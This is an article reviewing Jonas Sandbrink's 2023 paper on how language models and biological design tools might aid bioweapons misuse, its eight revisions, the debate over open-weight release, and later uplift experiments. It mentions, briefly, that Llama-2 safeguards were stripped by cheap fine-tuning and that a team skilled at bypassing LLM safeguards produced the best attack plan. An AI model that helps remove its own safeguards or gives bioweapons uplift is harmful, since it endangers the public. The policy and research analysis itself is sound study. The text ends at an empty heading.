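# Jonas Sandbrink's paper on AI and biological misuse in the debate over open-weight models

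## What the paper says, and how its text changed during 2023

In June 2023, Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at the University of Oxford, posted *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* on the preprint server arXiv. In the paper, he examined how artificial intelligence (AI) might help people who want to cause disease on purpose, and argued that two kinds of AI system create different dangers. Large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, could give more people access to existing biological knowledge. Biological design tools (BDTs), which learn from biological data and help scientists design proteins or other biological agents, could increase the harm that the most skilled people are able to do. The paper became a reference point in the debate over whether developers should publish their most powerful models. Sandbrink had posted eight versions by 23 December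 2023, and they differ on points that matter to that debate.

Sandbrink wrote the paper as a doctoral student at Oxford's Nuffield Department of Medicine, with funding from Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker that also supports research on AI risk. He had previously worked on vaccine platforms and the epidemiology of infectious disease. An undated profile from the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, was written before he finished the doctorate. It lists recent work as Biological Security Advisor at the UK Cabinet Office and as a biosecurity adviser for Google DeepMind, but gives no dates for either role. His thesis, *Panoptic dual-use management* (2023), was added to Oxford's archive on 11 November 2023 and covers the same two technologies as the paper, calling BDTs "biodesign tools". Its main proposal is that funders should treat the risk of misuse as economists treat pollution,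 as a harm that a project imposes on everyone else.

A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A model whose developer publishes the weights is called open-weight, though Sandbrink, like most people writing in 2023, said "open-source". Anyone can run and modify such a model, and nobody can recall it. Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer can then refuse some requests, watch for suspicious patterns and withdraw the model.

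Whether this matters for biology depends on uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. A chatbot that provides alarming facts gives no uplift if a search engine would have found them as quickly. In *NIST AISI RFI* (2024), a submission to the US government, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) defined uplift similarly and urged officials to measure it with and without developers' safeguards. The corresponding idea for release decisions is marginal risk, the risk that publishing a model adds to existing risk.

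### Barriers and ceiling

Sandbrink defined LLMs as systems that learn mainly from natural language and "can instruct and conduct research". His examples include GPT-4, BioGPT (a model for biomedical text) and ChemCrow, in which a language model operates chemistry software. He defined BDTs as systems that learn from biological data and are used to design new proteins or other biological agents. These include the protein design programs ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion, and ProGen2, a model that generates protein sequences.

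He paired these classes with two measures of danger, the barriers that make misuse hard for most people and the ceiling on the harm that the most capable actors could do. Either can change without the other. A better textbook brings more people up to the state of the art without advancing it, while a new instrument in a leading laboratory advances it but doesn't help most people reach it.

Sandbrink argued that LLMs could lower barriers to biological misuse in four ways. They could teach users by bringing scattered sources together and explaining them at the level each user needs. They could help with planning, including choosing what to attempt. As "AI lab assistants", they could guide users through laboratory work and help when an experiment fails. Combined with laboratory robots, they could carry out experiments themselves, which he called autonomous science. The first of these had more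 support than the last in 2023, when chatbots were already teaching people about many subjects but autonomous science was mostly a forecast.

Sandbrink uses historical cases to support the argument about teaching. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried and failed to make biological weapons. Shrestha Rath (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, recounts that the cult was confused about the basic biology of an agent it wanted to use. From such cases, Sandbrink reasons roughly that Aum had the will to kill but failed in part because it did not know things that experts knew, and that a similar group might get further with a chatbot, which could explain those things.

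The argument's weak point is its account of why the cult failed. If a lack of knowledge was what held the cult back, better explanations would have changed the outcome. But if the cult would then have struggled with lab work or with managing its own people, better explanations would only have brought it to the next obstacle. Rath's other example, Iraq's weapons programme, has the same problem. Iraq had suitable equipment but never turned one of its weapons into a more dangerous form, and Rath concedes that attributing this to a lack of expertise is speculation.

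Sandbrink took the difficulty of laboratory work seriously. Some of that work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written protocols do not convey, such as how a culture should look or which of several possible mistakes has ruined a result. People usually acquire it by working beside someone who has it. Sandbrink suggested that LLMs might supply part of it, because they learn from informal discussion forums as well as formal publications and can adapt their advice to the user's setting. He left open whether that would be enough for someone with little laboratory experience. He thought existing LLMs might already be helping a narrower group, technical experts in one field who needed to learn a neighbouring one.

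Autonomous science could ease the organisational obstacle. A secret programme needs many people who can cooperate and keep quiet, and robots directed by an LLM could reduce that number. Sandbrink also described how AI could increase the risk without providing any uplift, since more people may attempt to make biological weapons if they believe AI has made it easy. As a precedent he cited al-Qaeda, which pursued anthrax in earnest after US officials had publicly worried about bioterrorism.

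How much lower barriers matter depends on how many people the barriers were holding back. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says that "most people don't want to do terrorism". The few who do rarely have the necessary expertise, but that is less reassuring as expertise becomes easier to acquire. Sandbrink's argument requires that lack of skill be the main obstacle for at least a few motivated people.

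Sandbrink described three dangers from biological design tools (BDTs). The gravest is the creation of a pathogen worse than any known. Evolution favours traits that help a pathogen spread, and according to a long-standing hypothesis, this limits how deadly it becomes. A designed pathogen need not stay within that limit. BDTs might also make biological weapons more attractive to states. Governments, including those of the United States and Iraq, had doubted the military value of such weapons because they stored poorly, could harm the side that used them and had uncertain effects. More predictable and better targeted weapons would remove some of those doubts.

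The remaining danger is that BDTs could undermine controls that identify agents by their taxonomy or genetic sequence. These controls include gene synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA check who is ordering and whether the sequence is dangerous. A BDT could produce something with a harmful function but an unfamiliar sequence. Sandbrink treated this as the most near-term of the three dangers. It fits his scheme least well, though, because a design that evades screening gets around a barrier without necessarily being more harmful than existing agents, so it need not raise the ceiling. He also expected that LLMs and autonomous science tools might eventually raise the ceiling. "LLMs lower barriers, BDTs raise the ceiling" therefore describes the main effect of each class of tool.

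A schematic figure in the paper combines the two classes, with and without each. In words, it comes to this:

| | Without BDTs | With BDTs |
|---|---|---|
| **Without LLMs** | Few people can misuse biology, and the ceiling stays where it is | Few people can misuse biology, but those few can do more harm |
| **With LLMs** | More people can misuse biology, up to the existing ceiling | More people can misuse biology, and they can reach a higher ceiling |

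The bottom right cell worried Sandbrink most. If LLMs doubled the number of capable people and BDTs doubled the harm each could do, the total potential harm would quadruple (the numbers are illustrative). An LLM would have to help a non-expert operate the design tool and then help turn the design from a computer file into a physical agent, so the existence of both technologies would not be enough.

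Sandbrink later signed *Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*, a statement associated with a forum of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, alongside the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the geneticist George Church. The signatories used the same vocabulary, writing that AI is likely to lower barriers for malicious actors and could "raise the ceiling on what is possible". They still attributed the higher ceiling to biological tools in particular, but mostly wrote of "AIxBio capabilities" as one thing.

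### Where the boundary gives way

Protein language models borrow their design from LLMs, but Sandbrink counted them as biological design tools (BDTs) because they learn from biological sequences. This suits his purposes, since a model that outputs protein sequences cannot give a beginner instructions for an experiment. A weakness of the BDT definition is that it covers only design. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), models of proteins and genomes also predict molecular properties and evaluate mutations. Many documents from 2025 and 2026 therefore use the wider term "biological tool", which includes systems that predict or analyse but do not design. The 2026 review cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

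An LLM fine-tuned on biological data, meaning that it was trained further on this narrower material after its initial training, is harder to classify. Such a model has learned from both kinds of data and might both explain and design, so Sandbrink's definitions put it in both classes. He acknowledged in his conclusion that the distinction "might blur" as developers built systems of this sort. Finding out whether a particular model helps beginners, experts or both requires testing, because its training data will not settle the question.

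An LLM can also operate a BDT. The two systems stay separate and the definitions hold, but the user deals only with the LLM. Sandbrink expected LLMs to let people use specialist software through plain language. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes a more advanced arrangement, in which AI agents (LLM-based systems that carry out long tasks on their own) coordinate several biological tools, from scientific reasoning to laboratory automation. The Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says this "may increasingly" happen. If the design tool is already public, a developer who controls access to the LLM can cut off the LLM's guidance but not the tool.

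The hardest case for Sandbrink's scheme is a BDT whose designs work without laboratory testing. He limited the higher ceiling of harm to sophisticated actors because making a novel agent takes repeated rounds of design, building and testing. Each round requires skill and money, and leaves traces that intelligence services can detect. A tool whose first design reliably worked would remove much of that labour, and so would lower barriers even without an LLM.

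Design tools have moved some way in that direction. In the summer of 2023, Sandbrink wrote that they could design proteins with relatively simple functions and might "eventually" design whole organisms. About two years later, in September 2025, scientists used an AI model to design complete, though very small, genomes for new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2026 interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange, reports that many were viable and that some outperformed existing viruses of the same family. The scientists still had to build the viruses in a laboratory to learn which ones worked, and Sandbrink's argument that only experts could reach the higher ceiling of harm depends on this need for testing.

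### Eight versions in seven months

The paper's strongest claim about LLMs is in the abstract of versions 1 to 3, from June and July 2023. Sandbrink wrote there that LLMs "are already able" to give information that could have made past weapons efforts succeed. In versions 6 to 8, he wrote that LLMs "might" provide dual-use information, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, and so remove some of the barriers those efforts met. The later claim is weaker because it describes a possibility rather than an existing ability, and because removing some barriers might not have been enough for the efforts to succeed.

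Rath's summary appeared on 2 August, when only the paper's early wording was available. It therefore gave readers the stronger version of Sandbrink's claim, that GPT-4 as it stood that summer could have helped past programmes overcome technical hurdles that had stopped them.

The paper's treatment of evidence shifted in the same direction. Sandbrink cited an exercise at MIT by Soice and colleagues, in which students questioned chatbots about pandemic pathogens. The exercise had no control group of comparable students using only a search engine, so it could not measure uplift. Sandbrink did not mention this in version 1. In version 2 he noted it, but added that he would expect a search-engine group to do worse, an estimate of uplift that no measurement supported. In version 8, of 23 December, he said plainly that there had been no control.

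His advice on open weights changed most. In version 2 he wrote that "the key to effective mitigation" of biosecurity risks from LLMs was for developers not to open-source them and to guard the weights against leaks. He argued that nobody can reliably predict what an LLM will be able to do before its training is complete. A model that looks harmless on release may become dangerous when someone fine-tunes it, and by then the developer cannot take it back. He also thought restrictions would work against less sophisticated actors, who are often opportunists and will not get past them. He considered control practical because only a few companies could afford to train the leading models.

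In the same passage, Sandbrink observed that open alternatives were often only a few months behind the leading models and that new methods were making training cheaper. This is the main difficulty for his advice, because if this continued, a company that kept its weights private would gain some months to prepare, and much of the lasting benefit would depend on other developers doing the same. He still argued in version 2 that waiting for more evidence before acting was "not a viable strategy".

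By version 4, of 5 August, Sandbrink was calling it "critical" not to open-source LLMs that were sufficiently powerful. This was still firm advice, but it now applied only above a threshold, which someone would have to define. In version 6, of 29 October, he asked for evidence on when the risks of open release outweigh its benefits. This is close to a question about marginal risk, and it allows for the answer that some capable models should be open. In the later abstract, he likewise writes that policymakers should carefully weigh options for restricted access against the benefits of releasing systems openly.

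He was more tentative about BDTs from the start. Most were already open, often the work of academic groups with no means of running a controlled service. In version 2 he called their open publication valuable and proposed only that people explore structured access for a subset, perhaps through a publicly maintained platform that checks users' credentials. He doubted that restrictions would stop the actors he associated with BDTs, who would have legitimate access or the skill to get around a block. He put more faith in stopping them through intelligence work, law enforcement and stronger norms against biological weapons. He therefore opposed openness least for BDTs, the systems he thought could raise the ceiling of harm, and his paper's case against open weights is mostly about LLMs.

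Sandbrink's recommendation on gene synthesis screening changed least. In version 2 he wanted governments to mandate baseline screening, and in the later abstract he still called universal, improved screening essential. Screening happens when a design is turned into physical material, so it applies whether the help came from an LLM or a biological design tool, and whether or not the developer had published the weights.

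## The arguments over releasing model weights, and how each side used the paper

Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 language models in July 2023, a month after Sandbrink posted the first version of his paper. OpenAI and Anthropic were offering their strongest models only through structured access, partly because of worries about misuse. In the debate that followed, advocates of restricting the release of weights cited Sandbrink's paper in support, while a critic examined it as an example of how little evidence they had.

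### The case for withholding weights

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some general-purpose models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, released their paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, in September 2023.

Those who favour withholding weights argue that a developer who does so can still publish them later, once testing has shown the model to be safe or society has built defences, but can't take them back after publishing. If someone then discovers a dangerous ability, users can keep their copies and ignore any corrected version. Most users of ordinary software want corrections because corrections protect them, but a safety update to an AI model often removes an ability, which gives anyone who wanted that ability a reason to keep the old version.

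Publication also ends the developer's control over safeguards. Under structured access, a company can even inspect customers' fine-tuning data, but people who hold the weights can run the model without the company's filters and train away its refusals. A test of the model as released therefore gives a poor idea of what the public will soon be using, and Seger and colleagues wanted developers to test modified versions as well. The high cost of training also offers little protection once the weights are public. Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million, but that using it to answer a 750-word prompt cost no more than six cents.

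All this matters only if the model can do serious harm, which was mainly a concern about future models. In July 2023, after biosecurity experts tested its models, Anthropic reported that LLMs without safeguards could speed up biological misuse compared with the internet alone. It called the effect "likely small today" but thought it might become serious within two to three years. Seger and colleagues considered it "prudent to assume" that the next generation of models could bring extreme risks.

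Defenders of open software often argue that publication helps people find and fix flaws. Seger and colleagues answered with a framework by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. Under this framework, whether publication helps defenders more than attackers depends on whether attackers could get the same knowledge elsewhere and how easily defenders can make and distribute fixes. Publishing software usually favors defenders, but publishing AI models does so less, because researchers understand the models' inner workings poorly and fixes tend to be partial. Seger and colleagues called this conclusion tentative. They didn't work out what biological knowledge attackers could find elsewhere, and their critics later focused on that gap.

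They recommended measures milder than a ban: risk assessments before release, intermediate options such as staged release and access for vetted researchers, and government enforcement where the stakes were high enough. They wrote that openness had so far brought net benefits for most AI development, including outside scrutiny and less concentrated control. They also warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage. In a footnote, they wrote, "we do not claim that existing models are already too risky".

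Releasing model weights is irreversible, which is a good reason to be careful, but that doesn't determine how long to wait. Waiting helps only if it brings better evidence or better defences before a rival publishes something similar.

Seger and colleagues cited Sandbrink in at least three places. In the main passage, they listed abilities that future models might have, including "making it easier for non-experts to access known biological weapons" and helping to create new ones. The first matches Sandbrink's account of LLMs, but the second is closer to his account of biological design tools (BDTs), although he did expect LLMs to help people use such tools. Seger and colleagues therefore attributed to one class of model the two dangers that he had separated. Their paper did not cover specialised biological models, though they advised similar care with them.

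One bibliography dates Sandbrink's paper to 12 August 2023. In the version current that month, he called it "critical" not to open-source sufficiently powerful LLMs. But he also wrote that it "remains an open question" how much better LLMs were than search engines at teaching dangerous subjects. Supporters and critics of restriction could therefore both cite the paper accurately for their own side.

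### Two exercises at MIT

Sandbrink had run no experiment of his own. Most of the public evidence that people cited in 2023 came from two exercises led by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described a class in which three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in science, questioned chatbots for an hour about how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots seldom refused, and they named four candidate viruses and gave advice on later stages, from planning to laboratory problems. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had identified a credible pandemic virus, LLMs would make it accessible to many people, including some with little laboratory experience.

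The design of the exercise by Soice and colleagues can't support such a strong conclusion. In their methods section, they call it "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". The students had already heard experts discuss biological risk, the results came from what each group reported at the end of the hour, and no comparison group used a search engine instead. Soice and colleagues also acknowledged that chatbots could not yet give a non-expert enough guidance to reliably cause a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to start one.

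The exercise has even less to do with open weights. The students used some open models, along with GPT-4, Bing and Bard, to which the developers controlled access. If anything, it showed that structured access was preventing little at the time, though the companies could still improve their safeguards afterwards. Soice and colleagues also recommended leaving the most dangerous publications out of the training data, which they put at under 1% of the papers in PubMed, a large biomedical database. This would suit open models too, because removing a model's refusals can't recover material it never learned, though someone might teach it that material later.

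In October 2023, Esvelt's group addressed the release of weights directly in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). The organisers recruited 17 people, from complete novices to graduate students in synthetic biology, to play bioterrorists trying to obtain a historical influenza virus. They chose this virus because it was unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today. Participants questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, then the largest LLM with public weights, one with its ordinary safeguards and one without.

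The organisers told participants to make malicious intent obvious in their requests. Safeguards in 2023 often failed against disguised requests, but even an ordinary Llama model could recognise an open request for help with mass murder. Its refusals could therefore stand in for those of a future model with nearly perfect safeguards. The modified version showed what would happen once people had that model's weights.

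The ordinary version almost always refused to answer, while the modified version almost always tried. No participant gathered all the necessary information in the one to three hours available, although one came very close. When the organisers questioned the modified version themselves, it could supply the missing pieces. But the organisers already knew what to ask and could recognise a wrong answer, whereas participants lost considerable time to facts and references the model had invented.

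Gopal and colleagues gave good evidence that safeguards can be removed once a model's weights are published. They estimated that training the model would cost $3 million to $6 million, whereas the uncensored version had cost about $200 to make. Their evidence on uplift is much weaker. Participants could search the web throughout, and no group used the web alone, so the exercise compared a chatbot that would answer malicious questions with one that would refuse. Only 11 of the 17 participants followed the instruction to ask only openly malicious questions. Gopal and colleagues also trained the uncensored version further on virology papers, which did not noticeably improve it. This is slight evidence against Sandbrink's early warning that fine-tuning could make a harmless model dangerous, but it was a single attempt that cost about $20.

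They anticipated the complaint that the information was already on the internet, and replied that they had never claimed it was unobtainable elsewhere. They claimed that a tutor makes it easier to understand the information and judge what is feasible, and that this ease changes what people do. This is plausible, but measuring it would have required a comparison group with only internet access.

Gopal and colleagues wrote that existing models "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which open release does more harm than good, but that future models would. They proposed making developers who publish or leak weights liable for catastrophic damage, whoever causes it, and requiring them to carry insurance. They based this on nuclear power, where plant owners are liable regardless of fault. Premiums would rise with a model's biological ability, so weak models would stay cheap to publish.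 Insurers would still have to estimate the risk, which would require evidence that the exercises had not provided.

### The critics' case

In *Propaganda or Science* (November 2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn checked the citations on biological risk in the policy paper by Seger and colleagues and judged that none gave good evidence for banning powerful open LLMs.

1a3orn set two tests that such evidence should pass. First, the model must offer something that people can't easily get from other sources. Stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder is pointless when an encyclopedia explains it. Second, missing information must be a real obstacle to making the weapon. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks. If knowledge makes up only 0.1% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon,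 an LLM can remove at most that 0.1%.

By these tests, Sandbrink's paper was not evidence. 1a3orn called Sandbrink's account of LLMs as teachers "reasonable speculation" and noted that it ended with a hedge about search engines. Sandbrink also left open how much tacit knowledge matters. His argument that AI might tempt more people to try because it makes biology look easy would apply equally to YouTube videos and textbooks. His passage on planning an attack relied on a one-hour classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues, which had no control group. Seger and colleagues also cited that exercise directly, so the two citations relied on the same source.

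The complaint was mainly that others had cited Sandbrink's paper, a hedged account of what might happen, to support a claim about what models could do. That autumn, Sandbrink revised the paper to say that the risks were "still largely speculative" and to ask for studies that compared AI with the internet.

1a3orn thought Anthropic's statements were the best of the evidence, but Anthropic had published only its conclusions from more than 150 hours of expert testing. Outsiders couldn't tell what Anthropic meant by "small", or whether the experts had spent a comparable amount of time searching the internet.

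1a3orn also objected that almost all of the weak papers had funding from Open Philanthropy. Sandbrink acknowledges such funding, as do Gopal and colleagues. Sandbrink also thanks Seger's co-author Markus Anderljung for comments, and Soice worked on both MIT exercises. Because of these ties, readers should not count the papers as several independent groups reaching the same result, though the ties don't show that anyone's reasoning was wrong.

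In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed the demand for a proper comparison into a framework for judging open models by their marginal risk. A US government consultation on open weights used the same idea. For a release decision, the model has to be compared with everything people could use if the developer kept the weights private, and neither MIT exercise made that comparison. Those alternatives include search engines, chatbots under structured access and models that others have already published.

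Kapoor and Bommasani also co-wrote a wider review that December, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024). It examined the evidence on LLMs and biological tools and concluded that no existing system of either kind posed an immediate risk. Of the four LLM studies it listed, only the classroom exercise lacked an internet comparison. The other three, including RAND's, found either no statistically significant uplift or a "minor" uplift of unclear significance.

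Peppin and colleagues added that getting information is only an early step between intending harm and making and releasing a living agent. They knew of no study that had connected access to an LLM with success at the later stages. They also pointed to the limits of AlphaFold, a biological tool that predicts protein structures. Researchers had found its predictions less useful for some drug design work than experimentally determined structures, and Peppin and colleagues took such weaknesses as a sign that misuse would be hard too.

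Both conclusions go somewhat beyond the evidence. A small study that finds no significant effect may have missed a moderate one, and AlphaFold's trouble with drug design is weak evidence about other tools. Some of the authors also worked at Cohere and Mistral AI, which release open-weight models, so both sides have interests at stake. Still, Peppin and colleagues asked for better experiments and did not rule out danger from later systems.

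### The replies

In comments on 1a3orn's post, several readers pointed out that Seger and colleagues had not proposed banning any current model, and quoted the footnote as proof. 1a3orn accepted that the post should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but replied that the policy paper's recommendations were for the present, while its factual claims were about models that might be a long way off.

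One of the people behind the Gopal study conceded that it did not show a significant increase in risk from the open models of the day, but stood by the claim about future ones. The concession removes most of what the study might have shown about uplift but does not affect its finding about safeguards.

A SecureBio employee, who disclosed that Open Philanthropy funded the organisation, gave a different explanation for the thin public evidence, saying that biosecurity researchers often withhold their best evidence because publishing it could help an attacker. The employee admitted that this makes errors hard to catch, since outsiders can't check what is withheld. 1a3orn replied that people who want laws passed based on secret information must be unusually careful with the reasoning they do publish, and should invite opponents to work with them.

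The charge about funding was weaker. 1a3orn had cited a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who argued that developing a weapon is a far greater obstacle than knowing how to make one. Commenters noted that Open Philanthropy had also funded that institute, so it had not funded only people who reached the alarming conclusion.

### What the dispute turns on

Much of the disagreement is about who has to prove what, and when. By the end of 2023, hardly anyone in the debate was claiming that existing open models had made biological attacks much easier. Advocates of withholding weights thought that waiting for proof was dangerous, because proof might come after the weights had been released. Critics thought that an unproven claim about future models could justify restrictions indefinitely. The two to three years in Anthropic's forecast ended in July 2026. *Artificial intelligence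 and biosecurity*, from that September, counts AI agents and automated laboratories among recent advances, whereas Sandbrink had placed autonomous science in the longer term. Experiments with newer models can therefore test the forecast, which was impossible in 2023.

People disagree about the right baseline for judging risk. A defender of open models commented under 1a3orn's post that AI will obviously become useful for making weapons, as paper and electric light are, and that what would matter is evidence that it helps with weapons more than with other work. Another reader preferred to ask whether it helps attackers more than defenders. A test based on marginal risk also has a problem. If each new open model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass while the total risk climbs.

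Whether lack of information is what stops attackers matters more than any of this, and 1a3orn's percentages understate the problem because the odds of overcoming each obstacle multiply. Suppose one would-be attacker in ten could learn what to do, and one in a hundred of those could then do the laboratory work, so that one in a thousand would succeed. A perfect tutor would raise that to one in a hundred, a tenfold increase, even though laboratory work remained the greater obstacle. But this assumes that the people the tutor teaches are as good in a laboratory as those who would have learned unaided. If most people with the laboratory skills already have the knowledge, the tutor adds far less.

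Both sides cited Esvelt's estimate that about 30,000 people had the skills to assemble an influenza virus. Gopal and colleagues wrote "as many as 30,000" to show how widespread the ability already was, while Peppin and colleagues wrote "only 30,000" to show how few people had it.

The dispute centred on LLMs, even though most BDTs were already open and were, on Sandbrink's account, the systems that could raise the ceiling of harm. One reason is that each company training a leading LLM still had to choose whether to publish it, so the debate could influence that decision. Most BDT developers had already made that choice, and Sandbrink had little faith in access controls for BDTs. LLMs were also easier to test. Students with a chatbot could produce some kind of result in an afternoon, while finding out whether a design tool helps an expert takes experts and usually a laboratory.

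Openness in biology also had concrete benefits. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, researchers used protein language models during the Covid-19 pandemic to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Peppin and colleagues nevertheless advised policymakers to focus more on models built for biology, which the argument over weights had mostly left aside, and less on general-purpose models as a whole.

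## What experiments have found since

Unlike both MIT exercises, a study by RAND, a US policy research organisation, compared teams that had an LLM and the internet with teams that had only the internet. RAND published a preliminary report on 16 October 2023. In its summary, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, RAND said that AI could generate concerning text but left its practical effect to future research. The results came in January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest named Sandbrink's paper among the concerns they were responding to. Their study bears on his claim that LLMs could help people plan an attack.

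### Planning an attack

Mouton and colleagues wrote four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. Teams of three researchers played the attackers, and each team had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a detailed plan. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had LLM A, and one also had LLM B. Mouton and colleagues assigned the 12 teams at random and did not reveal which models LLM A and LLM B were.

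Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biologists judged whether the biology was feasible, and the security experts judged whether the attackers could carry out the operation. The judges met for two days to discuss their disagreements before giving final scores. Mouton and colleagues then combined the biology and security scores into a "viability" score by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product).

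They used the geometric mean because an attack needs both the biology and the operations to work. Suppose one plan scores 9 for biology and 1 for operations, while another scores 5 for both. Both have an ordinary average of 5, although nobody could carry out the first plan. The geometric mean is √(9 × 1) = 3 for the first plan and √(5 × 5) = 5 for the second.

| Team's resources | Average viability | Difference from internet alone | p-value |
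|---|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 3.52 | – | – |
| Internet and LLM A | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both LLM groups together | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

Teams with an LLM did slightly worse on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If LLMs made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time, and researchers usually look for a figure below 5%. The judges rated none of the plans satisfactory.

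With so few teams, the study could detect only large effects. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a change of about one point, and that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a change of 0.22. The study could easily have missed a half-point improvement in plans from using an LLM.

Three extra teams showed how much depended on a team's members. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs, and they produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans despite having an LLM. The third, made up of people skilled at getting round LLM safeguards, produced the best plan. However, only four judges scored that plan, and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues also concluded from the chat logs and interviews that the team owed its biology score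 to careful reading of academic papers, not to the LLM.

The chatbots' safeguards make the study by Mouton and colleagues hard to apply to open-weight models. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet. LLM B refused less often, but users had to check its answers. The team did not test models without safeguards, so their result is better evidence about the chatbots companies offered in summer 2023 than about what those models could have done with their refusals removed.

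The study also covered only planning, with no laboratory work, and the researchers did not examine biological design tools (BDTs). They expected carrying out a plan to be harder than writing one, and noted that only 36 of about 210,000 recorded terrorist attacks over 50 years had used a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND's unqualified conclusion that LLMs do not increase the danger of biological attacks by non-state groups. A study of twelve teams can't establish that. Mouton and colleagues write more cautiously elsewhere in the report that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

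### Teaching novices

Sandbrink also argued that LLMs could teach beginners and guide them through laboratory work. By 2025 there was good reason to take this seriously, because OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took a test of virology troubleshooting. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, had written the test to capture hands-on knowledge. Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher, suggested to Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit because they can't hold all the separate pieces in their heads without years of experience to connect them, whereas an LLM can. Sandbrink had similarly suggested that LLMs might supply some tacit knowledge. But a model that answers experts' questions well may still be little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask.

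Two studies published in early 2026 tested what novices could do with the leading models of mid-2025. One took place entirely on computers and the other in a laboratory.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between using LLMs and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and the researchers assigned each to one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

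Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts who used only the internet on three of the four question sets those experts had answered. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may overstate how well the novices did by comparison. The LLMs often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that many participants failed to get the models' best answers or overruled good ones. Nearly 90% said they had little trouble with safeguards.

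The laboratory trial had a much less dramatic result. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use LLMs and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Everyone had the same four hours of training in using LLMs. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on tasks that together resembled making a virus, in this case a harmless one, from its genetic sequence.

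Participants received goals, a stocked laboratory and safety training, but had to work out the techniques themselves. The LLMs ran without the extra filters that companies use to block dangerous biological answers, so those filters can't explain the result, whereas refusals may explain RAND's. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues had decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

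Despite this result, there were signs that LLMs helped somewhat. In the cell task, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant. The LLM group also finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the LLM group had completed 21 of them. After seeing the results, they pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The low end of that range would mean that LLMs made success less likely.

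So few participants completed the core tasks that the main comparison was weak. Hong and colleagues calculated that if LLMs had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The trial was much larger than RAND's exercise, but it couldn't rule out an effect large enough to matter. Participants also had a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through from start to finish.

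### Why the two results differ

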